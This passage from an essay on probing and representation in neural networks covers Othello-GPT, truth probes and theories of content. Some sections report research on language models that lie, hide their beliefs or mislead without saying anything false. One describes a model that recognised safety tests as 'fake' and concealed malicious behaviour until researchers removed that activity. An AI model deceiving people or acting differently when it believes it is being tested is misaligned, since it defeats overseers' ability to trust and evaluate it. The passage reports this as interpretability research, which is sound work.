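The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large one is nearly as accurate on random ones. Selectivity can also change how one compares layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 per cent against 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer just because that layer makes individual words easier to identify.

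Later researchers questioned the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues that there is no difference between learning a task and probing for it, and recommends using the best probe available. *Conditional probing* (2021) instead measures how much usable information a vector adds to a baseline, such as the word alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case in which selectivity gave the wrong result. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, which made it look the least selective of the probes, although other tests had shown the opposite. A probe can look up a word's random tag from a vector that identifies the word, which contradicts the control task's assumption that vectors contain no information about random tags.

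Control tasks remain in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines probes that researchers make by subtracting the average vector for one set of prompts from the average for another. It compares them with probes made from shuffled labels and with random directions, taking into account how widely each control's scores vary. This variation matters because a score of 80 per cent means little if random directions average 50 per cent but often reach 80. All these controls help to establish that the information is in the vectors, but none can show that the network uses it.

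### Harding's three conditions

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his answer. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, and he buys shares according to his own. A probe may stand in the same relation to a network. Harding therefore proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property, with an experiment for each:

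| Condition | What it requires | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The vectors carry information about the property | Train a probe and test it on new inputs |
| Use | The system uses this information to perform its task | Remove the information from a vector and see whether the output gets worse |
| Misrepresentation | A vector can be wrong about the property | Take a case in which the system fails, correct the vector, and see whether the output improves |

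In the experiment on use, the output has to get worse in the way one would expect if the model used the removed information. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent after the words "the man with the children". If it relies on information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring each verb to about 50 per cent. If the model switches to "was", the intervention must have damaged something else. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give roughly the same answers as before. The intervention must also make the information unreadable by any method that later layers might plausibly use, not just by the one probe that the researchers trained.

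Harding illustrates misrepresentation by supposing that the language model BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher would change BERT's vector for the word until the probes classify it as a noun, leaving everything else unchanged. If BERT then assigns the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original vector had misrepresented the word.

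Others have dropped the third condition. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) includes counterparts of the first two but calls the third redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own, so the possibility of misrepresentation can't be used to test whether a state represents. The experiment is still worth doing because, unlike the other two, it traces a particular failure to a particular state. But a sceptic can describe the result without mentioning content, by saying that the vector for "waltzes" had a value usually found with verbs and that a value for nouns led to a better answer. The researcher also has to supply the correct label and decide what counts as a better answer, unless training already provides such a standard.

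### A board inside a language model

The best-known experiment on use concerns Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing black or white discs and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal play. They trained it only to predict a legal next move, without giving it the rules or any description of the board. Its error rate was 93.29 per cent before training and 0.01 per cent after. A version trained on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of just 0.02 per cent, so the model can't just have memorised games.

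Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the network's best layer, but about 25 per cent of the time on an untrained network, so the probes' own computation could not alone explain the low error rate.

To test whether the model used this information, the team picked a disc and adjusted the activation vector in small steps until the probe's output changed to the other colour. They repeated this at each later layer, because those layers also draw on earlier information that the change had not affected. If the model used the encoded information about the board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

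Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board in 1,000 cases. The model averaged 2.723 errors per case without an intervention and 0.12 when its internal board state was altered by the method of Li and colleagues. This is strong evidence that the model uses that state to predict moves. The experiment also produced an error on purpose, since the altered state did not match the actual game and the model chose its moves to fit the altered state. Harding's third experiment would do the reverse, starting with one of the model's rare illegal moves and testing whether correcting the model's representation of a square made the move legal.

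Nanda and colleagues also changed the account of what the states represent. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, with accuracy of up to 99.6 per cent. Linear probes for black and white never got above 75 per cent. If one number in the vector is 1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, then for a black disc it is 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The colour can't be read from that number alone, but a more complex probe can work it out by combining the number with whose turn it is.

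With the new probes, a single addition to the vector at each layer was enough to flip a disc, leaving 0.10 errors per case. Both kinds of intervention worked about equally well, so they don't show whether the content is "black" or "mine". The simpler code favours "mine", as does the finding that some parts of the model attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) applies new probing methods to several other language models, which adds evidence about what information the models contain but not about whether they use it.

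### Probes for truth

Anyone can check the state of an Othello board. Finding out whether a language model registers that a statement is true is much harder, because truth correlates with many other properties. Levinstein and Herrmann tested two kinds of probe on LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model made by Meta.

They trained the first kind on statements labelled true or false, a method from Azaria and Mitchell. The statements came from sets on topics such as cities, animals and companies, and the researchers tested each probe on a topic it had not been trained on. At the last layer, accuracy ranged from 72 per cent for companies to 97 per cent for capital cities. They then inserted a "not" into some of the statements:

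| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training with other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 17 per cent at the last layer, because negating the statements would have turned its correct answers into errors. The probes scored between these two figures. They seem to have found a feature that correlates with truth in simple positive sentences but not elsewhere.

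The second method, by Burns and colleagues, uses no labels. It trains a probe on pairs of statements that contradict each other, such as "the earth is flat" and "the earth is not flat". If p and q are the probe's probabilities for the two, training minimises

(1 − p − q)² + min(p, q)²

The first term requires the probabilities to add up to 1, and the second pushes them towards 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give only 0.0001, whichever statement is true.

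Levinstein and Herrmann's probes achieved a low loss, but they were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time. At the last layer, they gave positive sentences an average score of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, although only about half of each were true. The probes had mostly learned to detect the word "not". Hiding the grammar better might fix this, but not the more general problem. The probability that a statement is both true and widely believed and the probability that it isn't both also add up to 1, so a probe for that property would pass the same test.

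### Separating truth from its companions

Several common causes could lead a probe for truth to pick out a state that tracks something else. Reference books shape the texts a model trains on, and researchers also use them to label statements, so a state that tracks what these books assert will match the labels. The person who writes the dataset may also phrase true and false statements differently. When a model plays a character, the prompt determines both what the model says and much of its internal activity, just as the time of day determined both the bee's compass setting and the temperature.

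In an invented example, one probe perfectly tracks whether a statement is true, and another tracks whether people widely assert it. A dataset can separate these two candidates.

| | Ordinary set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| True, widely asserted | 90 | 50 |
| True, seldom asserted | 10 | 50 |
| False, widely asserted | 10 | 50 |
| False, seldom asserted | 90 | 50 |
| Score of the truth probe | 100% | 100% |
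| Score of the assertion probe | 90% | 50% |

No number of new statements from the ordinary set would reveal the difference. This weakens Harding's claim that success on unseen inputs shows that a correlation is exploitable in Shea's sense, which requires the correlation to hold for a single reason. A probe can succeed on unseen inputs because of how the dataset was built.

Balanced sets can separate only the candidates that someone has thought of, and only where researchers know the right label. Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that anyone can remove every rival, because the truth of the most useful statements is often in dispute. Labels can also be wrong. One set labels "humans have five senses" as true, which is widely believed but not clearly correct, so a probe for common belief would do better on that statement than a probe for truth.

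More recent tests separate truth from what a speaker would say. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three language models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, particularly at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers given under the same prompt. Holding the prompt fixed conditions on the common cause, so some of the probes' earlier success probably came from differences between prompts.

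Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, separated what a model says from what it believes. Cooney tested four lie detectors on 31 models that were told to lie, and all four worked better the more capable the model was. Cooney also tested 13 models trained to hide their beliefs, having verified those beliefs from the reasoning the models wrote before answering. Both detectors that used activations did much worse on these models. A detector that used the written reasoning still worked well, but partly because Cooney had verified the beliefs from the same kind of text.

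Even a perfect probe for truth would not detect every deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, showed that some models reliably mislead people without saying anything false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, identified three flawed assumptions in existing probes and proposed a probe that sorts statements into more than two classes. All of these studies concern the correlation between a model's internal states and truth, and the probes' failures show that this correlation is weaker or less general than it seemed. The studies do not test whether the models use the states that the probes read, and a model could still register truth in some way that none of the probes found.

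### Interventions by an unusual route

An intervention can rule out explanations that a dataset alone cannot. If a state is only correlated with what the network uses, changing that state alone should not change the output. But a change in the output doesn't always show how the network normally works.

Suppose a vector inside a network has two numbers, u and v. In ordinary use, u is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, but the later layers ignore it. They would respond strongly to v, but v is always 0. A probe with a weight of 1 on each number classifies the statements perfectly, since v never affects its score. A researcher then adds (1, 1) to the vector for a false statement, and the network's answer changes. The change comes entirely from v, so the researcher would be wrong to conclude that the network ordinarily uses u.

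Replacing the whole vector with one from an actual true statement would have avoided this mistake, because v would have stayed at 0 and the answer would not have changed. But Harding points out that two actual sentences rarely differ in only one property, and that this method relies on the borrowed vector being correct. Researchers can also compare their intervention with random changes of the same size. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a backup mechanism may restore the right answer after researchers remove information the network was using.

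Othello-GPT illustrates the difficulty. If it always computed its moves from the board, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about move 30 onwards, Nanda and colleagues often found the moves in the earlier layer, and this became more common towards the end of the game. They suggest that a simpler method may be enough when few squares are empty. Yet changing the model's representation of the board in late positions still changed the predicted moves, with only 0.112 errors per case. They conclude that the model still uses the board circuit late in the game, and hypothesise that it also has other circuits for predicting moves. The intervention shows that the represented board can determine the moves in such positions, but not that it did so in the games where the moves appeared first.

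### When any algorithm fits

Some researchers use *causal abstraction* to test whole algorithms instead of single properties. They pair each variable in a proposed algorithm with something in the network's activations, and check whether changing the variable has the same effect on the result as making the corresponding change in the network. This test seems much more demanding than finding a correlation.

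But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map between them can be arbitrarily complex. Roughly, a very powerful map can recover the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and then find activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The map then performs the computation that the theory attributes to the network. Shea excluded a similar case, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade, by requiring that a system's processing respond to the correspondence. The proof shows that even a causal experiment can't establish that a network meets this requirement if the map is unrestricted.

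Most researchers use linear maps, which can compute less on their own than more flexible maps can. Sutter and colleagues reply that this assumes networks encode information linearly, and that without the assumption nobody has a principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. The Othello experiments hold up fairly well against this objection, because a map that only adds a single fixed vector for each change can do little of the computation needed to play the game. The claim that the network uses the information about the board still depends on an assumption about how networks store information, and the interventions alone cannot establish that assumption.

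### Words that a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the output instead of from a labelled property. Their *Jacobian lens* measures how a small change in a vector at one layer would affect the words that the model produces, both immediately and later in the text. If a certain change raised the score for "done" by 2 in one context, 0 in another and 4 in a third, its average effect would be 2. In symbols, the lens for layer ℓ is

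J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where h is the activation vector and t′ is the same position in the text as t or a later one. The average covers a thousand prompts. Applying J to a vector, and then the model's usual last step, gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that the vector, on average, disposes the model to say.

When Gurnee and colleagues asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they suppressed the activity that the lens picks out, the model remained fluent but had trouble with complex reasoning. In some safety tests the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing the corresponding activity could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed.

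This is evidence of use, and it doesn't depend on anyone's labels. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens covers only concepts that have a single token, and that its readings are mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of the layers. They can also swap the activity for two words while keeping the rest of the vector fixed. Harding's test, however, requires information about other properties to stay the same, and the swap doesn't guarantee that.

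It is less clear that the experiments show misrepresentation. A state can dispose the model to say "fake" without being true or false. If the state does mean that the situation is a test, it was true in the safety tests, and removing it removed a correct representation. An experiment on misrepresentation would need a case where the lens shows "fake" during a genuine request, the model responds badly as a result, and removing that activity improves its response.

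## Does training give a network's internal states content that explains its behaviour?

Suppose an experiment shows that a network uses one of its internal states, and that the state correlates with some condition in the world. Calling the state a representation of that condition adds the claim that the state can be false. Training may justify this claim, because it shapes a network's states by feedback, and Shea counts learning with feedback as one source of functions.

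### How training stabilises a state

An invented network sorts photographs of farm animals. It has a state H that is either high (+1) or low (−1). The network multiplies H by a weight w and answers "horse" if the result is positive and "cow" if it is negative. Someone has given each training photograph a label y, which is +1 for "horse" and −1 for "cow". After each photograph, the training procedure changes the weight by

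Δw = η(yH − w)

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The product yH is 1 when H agrees with the label and −1 when it doesn't, so agreements pull w towards 1 and disagreements pull it towards −1. If H agrees with 96 per cent of the labels, w settles near 0.96 − 0.04, or 0.92. If H agreed with only half of them, w would hover around 0 and keep changing sign, so training would never settle which answer a high H produces.

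H therefore controls the answer because of what it correlated with during training, much as Dretske's animal reaches left because its inner state correlated with peanuts. This history also gives the relation a direction that correlation lacks, because training adjusted the network to fit the photographs without changing the horses to fit the network. A speaker in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* concludes that researchers need to know what an activation vector was optimised for, as well as what it does now. A reader of the dialogue adds that optimisation rules out coincidences. A murder mystery that matches a real murder by chance is not about that murder, because nothing made the author fit the story to it.

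Another reader doubts that training puts pressure on any particular component. A network could recognise objects perfectly with components for "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", given enough of them in the right arrangement. In the sorting network, for example, if a second state always had the same value as H, training would fix only the sum of their two weights, which could end up at 0.92 and 0, or at 2 and −1.08, depending on where they started. But natural selection also acts on whole animals, and hearts still have functions. The objection does show that a single state's function may be indefinite, which gives researchers a reason to look for functions in groups of states.

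### Cows at night

All the training photographs show animals by day. The farm then installs a camera that also works at night:

| | H high | H low |
|---|---|---|
| 100 horses by day | 96 | 4 |
| 100 cows by day | 4 | 96 |
| 100 horses at night | 94 | 6 |
| 100 cows at night | 60 | 40 |

A shifted correlation can explain the failure. By day, 96 of the 100 photographs that make H high contain a horse. At night, only 94 of 154 do (61 per cent), because the dark hides the horns and markings that kept H low for cows. The network's answer still depends on H, so it classifies 60 of the 100 cows as horses.

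If this explanation is right, forcing H low for those 60 photographs would change the answer to "cow", and lighting the yard would restore the old success rate. Retraining only the weight on the night photographs would lower it to about 0.34, because H now agrees with 134 of 200 labels. The weight would still be positive, so the answers wouldn't improve until training also changed what makes H high.

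The explanation by misrepresentation starts from the training. H came to control the answer because it correlated with horses, so its function is to be high when there is a horse, and a high H represents that a horse is there. At night this content is false 60 times, and each time the network does what would have been right if a horse had been there. This explanation predicts that anything else that learned to rely on H by day will make the same kind of mistake. For example, a later stage that uses H to order feed will order horse feed for cows. The prediction is useful, but it can be made without mentioning content, from the fact that this stage learned to rely on H while H correlated with horses.

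Calling the error a misrepresentation adds the claim that H itself was wrong. If H's content were instead that the animal has a certain outline, H would have been true of the night cows, and the mistake would lie in the step from the outline to the answer "horse". Forcing H low would correct the answer whichever of the two contents H has.

(A real researcher would first have to rule out a faulty measurement. As a reader of the dialogue points out, an apparent cat detector that also responds to raccoons may be an artefact of the method that found it, or later parts of the network may correct its errors.)

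The history of training may not be able to show that H was wrong. Another reader makes this point about a parallel case, a brain region that responds to horses. If no ancestor ever saw a cow at night, nothing selected against responding to one. This reader suggests that the response was instead a malfunction if it will be selected against in the future, for instance because a friend points out the cow's horns. But applied to the network, this would make whether H was false last night depend on whether the farm retrains the network next month.

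A better reply relies only on what happened during training. Horses contributed to the weight of 0.92, but cows at night didn't, because there weren't any in the training photographs. So "horse or cow at night" includes a condition that had no part in establishing H's role.

The same reply doesn't work against conditions that did contribute. Suppose ten of the training photographs showed mules that the labeller mistook for horses. H was high for all ten, and each raised the weight just as a photograph of a horse would have. H was correct for the mules if its function is to match the labels, but incorrect if its function comes from what the farm wanted. Shea's theory allows both learning and design to supply functions, so it doesn't obviously settle which function H has. His preference for unmediated explanations seems to favour the labels, because the formula for changing the weight contains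 the label and not the animal. To explain the weight in terms of horses, we have to add that the labeller could usually recognise them.

### Text or world

This problem arises on a much larger scale with language models, because their first training rewards them only for predicting text. If the training texts often repeat the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a model that predicts the myth has done what training rewarded. One speaker in the dialogue makes the same point about a language model that outputs the sentence "The earth is flat". The model seems to be predicting its text well, so only people applying their own standard can say that it misrepresents the earth.

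The worry descends from Stevan Harnad's *symbol grounding problem* (1990). Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from just a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which defines every string of symbols only by other strings. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a language model's vectors are any better connected to the world. They distinguish five things called grounding and argue that the problem concerns *referential grounding*, which is whatever connects a representation to the thing it is about. On their view, referential grounding requires a state to carry information about the thing and to have a history that gave it the function of doing so.

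They think the first condition is fairly easy to meet. People write about the world they live in, so their texts carry information about it. This link to the world is indirect, but most people know of enriched uranium only from hearing or reading about it, and their thoughts are still about uranium.

More kinds of data would not solve the problem on their own. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything a person perceives and does, and a network trained on millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds. The network's states for words would be richly linked to its states for sights, sounds and movements, but it would still be predicting recordings, as a language model predicts text.

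The second condition is harder to meet, because a language model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and success at this depends on the text alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that *reinforcement learning from human feedback* gives the model a further function. In this later stage of training, the model writes several answers to each prompt and people rank them by stated norms, which usually include truthfulness. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and the first is trained to write answers that the second scores highly. Because the reward depends partly on whether the answers fit the facts, they conclude that the model acquires the function of producing true statements, so a false answer fails by a standard that comes from the model's own training.

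However, the raters can reward only what they believe is true. Suppose they share a misconception about eight of 100 questions. A model that always answers correctly will lose marks on those eight, while one that says what the raters believe will lose none. This is the same problem as in the case of the mules. When the raters' beliefs differ from the facts, training favours a state that tracks the beliefs.

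Cojocariu (2026) raises a related objection in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* He argues that teleosemantics became credible by explaining creatures that evolved to feed and flee, and that it loses its explanatory force for systems that training selects for adequate language. These systems' connection to the world, he says, derives from that of human raters. He also concludes that no test conducted in language can distinguish grounding from sufficient mastery of language.

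Relying on other people's corrections can't be the fault by itself, since the child in Dretske's example also learned from a teacher, and a teacher who took bats for birds would have passed on the mistake. But the child can later meet birds without the teacher, while a model that gets all its feedback from raters has nothing else to correct it. Some newer systems can also be corrected by the results of their actions. In a blog post written after the 2026 publication of their paper *The Vector Grounding Problem*, and with the same title, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss robots whose training combines images, language and movement. At least some of a robot's states persist because they help it choose actions that succeed. This makes the case for functions that concern the world much stronger, because a gripper that misses an object has failed regardless of what anyone believes.

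Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text may be enough in formal domains such as board games. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, supports them with the more general point that a model trained only to predict may do so by tracking the truth. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, and they came to track the truth in some areas because it helped them reproduce. Othello-GPT likewise came to track the board through being trained to predict moves.

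How strongly training on prediction favours tracking the world depends on what produces the text. The position on an Othello board determines exactly which moves are legal, so nothing predicts the legal moves better than the position. What people write about the Great Wall depends on what they believe, so the truth helps to predict it only as far as their beliefs are true. Training therefore favours models that track the world in many areas, but it does so least where people are wrong.

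*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière decline to claim that it is. In their blog post, they say a theory of content for networks should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain error, identify the vehicles, and help predict what happens when researchers intervene. Predicting the effects of interventions requires only correlations and causes. Explaining error is the requirement for which functions matter. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the post, asks how a language model then differs from an ordinary industrial controller, since people tune both and judge whether they succeed. If having a tuned function were enough for content, the controller's states would have content too. Shea can accept that, as he does for his thermostat, but only because he doesn't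 claim that content always improves an explanation.

### When training continues

Suppose the farm later retrains its network to pick out animals that people can ride. Donkeys now count as correct, and when one appears, training strengthens H's connection to the answer. If content follows function, a high H in response to a donkey was false before the retraining and is true afterwards. But each training step changes the weights only slightly, and no single step seems to be the one where the content changed.

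A language model goes through several such stages of training. A state that first helped it predict what an encyclopedia would assert may later help it give answers that raters accept, or keep up a character that a company wants. The later training may leave the state almost unchanged and alter only how other parts of the network use it. The state could then have its old function, a new one, or both. Herrmann and Levinstein don't require a model's beliefs to stay stable while its weights are changing, and they leave open how stable the beliefs should be within a conversation. That seems sensible for measuring beliefs, but it doesn't settle which stage of training determines what the beliefs are about.

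A network's training history doesn't matter for predicting its behaviour. If a random number generator happened to produce the same weights, the resulting network would pass and fail the same tests. On a historical theory, that network's states would have no content, because nothing had selected them. The history does explain why a trained network succeeds when a randomly generated one would be very unlikely to. Egan could accept this explanation too, and treat "H represents a horse" as a gloss on it. A reader of the dialogue takes a similar view of the claim that a feature of a language model is about the Golden Gate Bridge, treating it as shorthand for predictions about what researchers would observe if they removed or amplified the feature.

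### Standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for a state that records whether a language model takes a statement to be true. None of them concerns the model's training history, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy.** The state should be right about settled matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** Rewording a statement shouldn't change the result, and the state should also work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test this without labels, as in the method of Burns and colleagues.
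- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and job applicants. If a high value meant "true" for cities and "false" for plants, the state would fail.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the state, together with other information, to decide what to write.

Accuracy matters because true beliefs are supposed to help explain a model's success. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable given the model's training data, which seems fairer when the training texts are misleading. They rejected this because reasonableness is harder to test and explains less about success.

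Their example of use is close to a test of whether truth explains success. A model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper or an apple. Researchers then shift its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If it now recommends the newspaper, its advice has got worse because the state no longer matches the facts. In practice, use is hard to test because nobody knows in general what a model does with its beliefs, and even a model that aims to deceive benefits from true beliefs.

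There is some evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that uniformity is a pragmatic standard. A model might track truth in a piecemeal way that is of no use to researchers, and better methods might later reveal a pattern in it. This fits Egan's view quite well, since whether a state counts as a belief then depends partly on what people can do with the description. The standards of accuracy and use are less open to this reading, because whether a model's advice gets worse when the state stops matching the world is a fact about the model.

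### Which conclusions need content

Much of what engineers want to know about a network requires no theory of content:

| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| An alarm on this state will catch bad outputs | A correlation that holds wherever the alarm operates |
| Changing this state will change the output | Evidence that the network uses the state |
| The network's answer was wrong | A standard, which its users can supply |
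| The state was wrong by the network's own standard | A function from training that concerns one condition and not its rivals |
| The model said something it believed to be false | A state that can itself be true or false, and that works as a belief |

For the first three, a reader of the dialogue seems right that safety researchers can accept a state with mixed triggers, or with no trigger that deserves to be called correct, as long as they can explain what the network does. The farm can repair its network without deciding whether H meant "horse" or "horse-shaped", because it knows that it wants the network to detect horses.

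Lies are a harder case because a model that repeats the myth about the Great Wall may have learned it from its training texts, or may register that it is false and repeat it to please the user. Better texts might fix the first problem, and different rewards might fix the second. To tell which problem a model has, researchers need to find an internal state that correlates with truth on settled questions and that the model uses when it isn't rewarded for pleasing anyone. They can then check the state's value for the myth. For this test, a reliable correlation that the model uses to produce its answers is enough.

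Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a language model that interviews job applicants, recommends some of them and gives its reasons. If an experiment shows that a state correlated with the applicants' gender drives the recommendations, the employer has grounds to stop using the model, whatever the state represents. The employer can also conclude that the stated reasons do not explain the recommendations. But to accuse the model of insincerity, the employer would have to show that the model has beliefs about its reasons and that what it wrote contradicts those beliefs.
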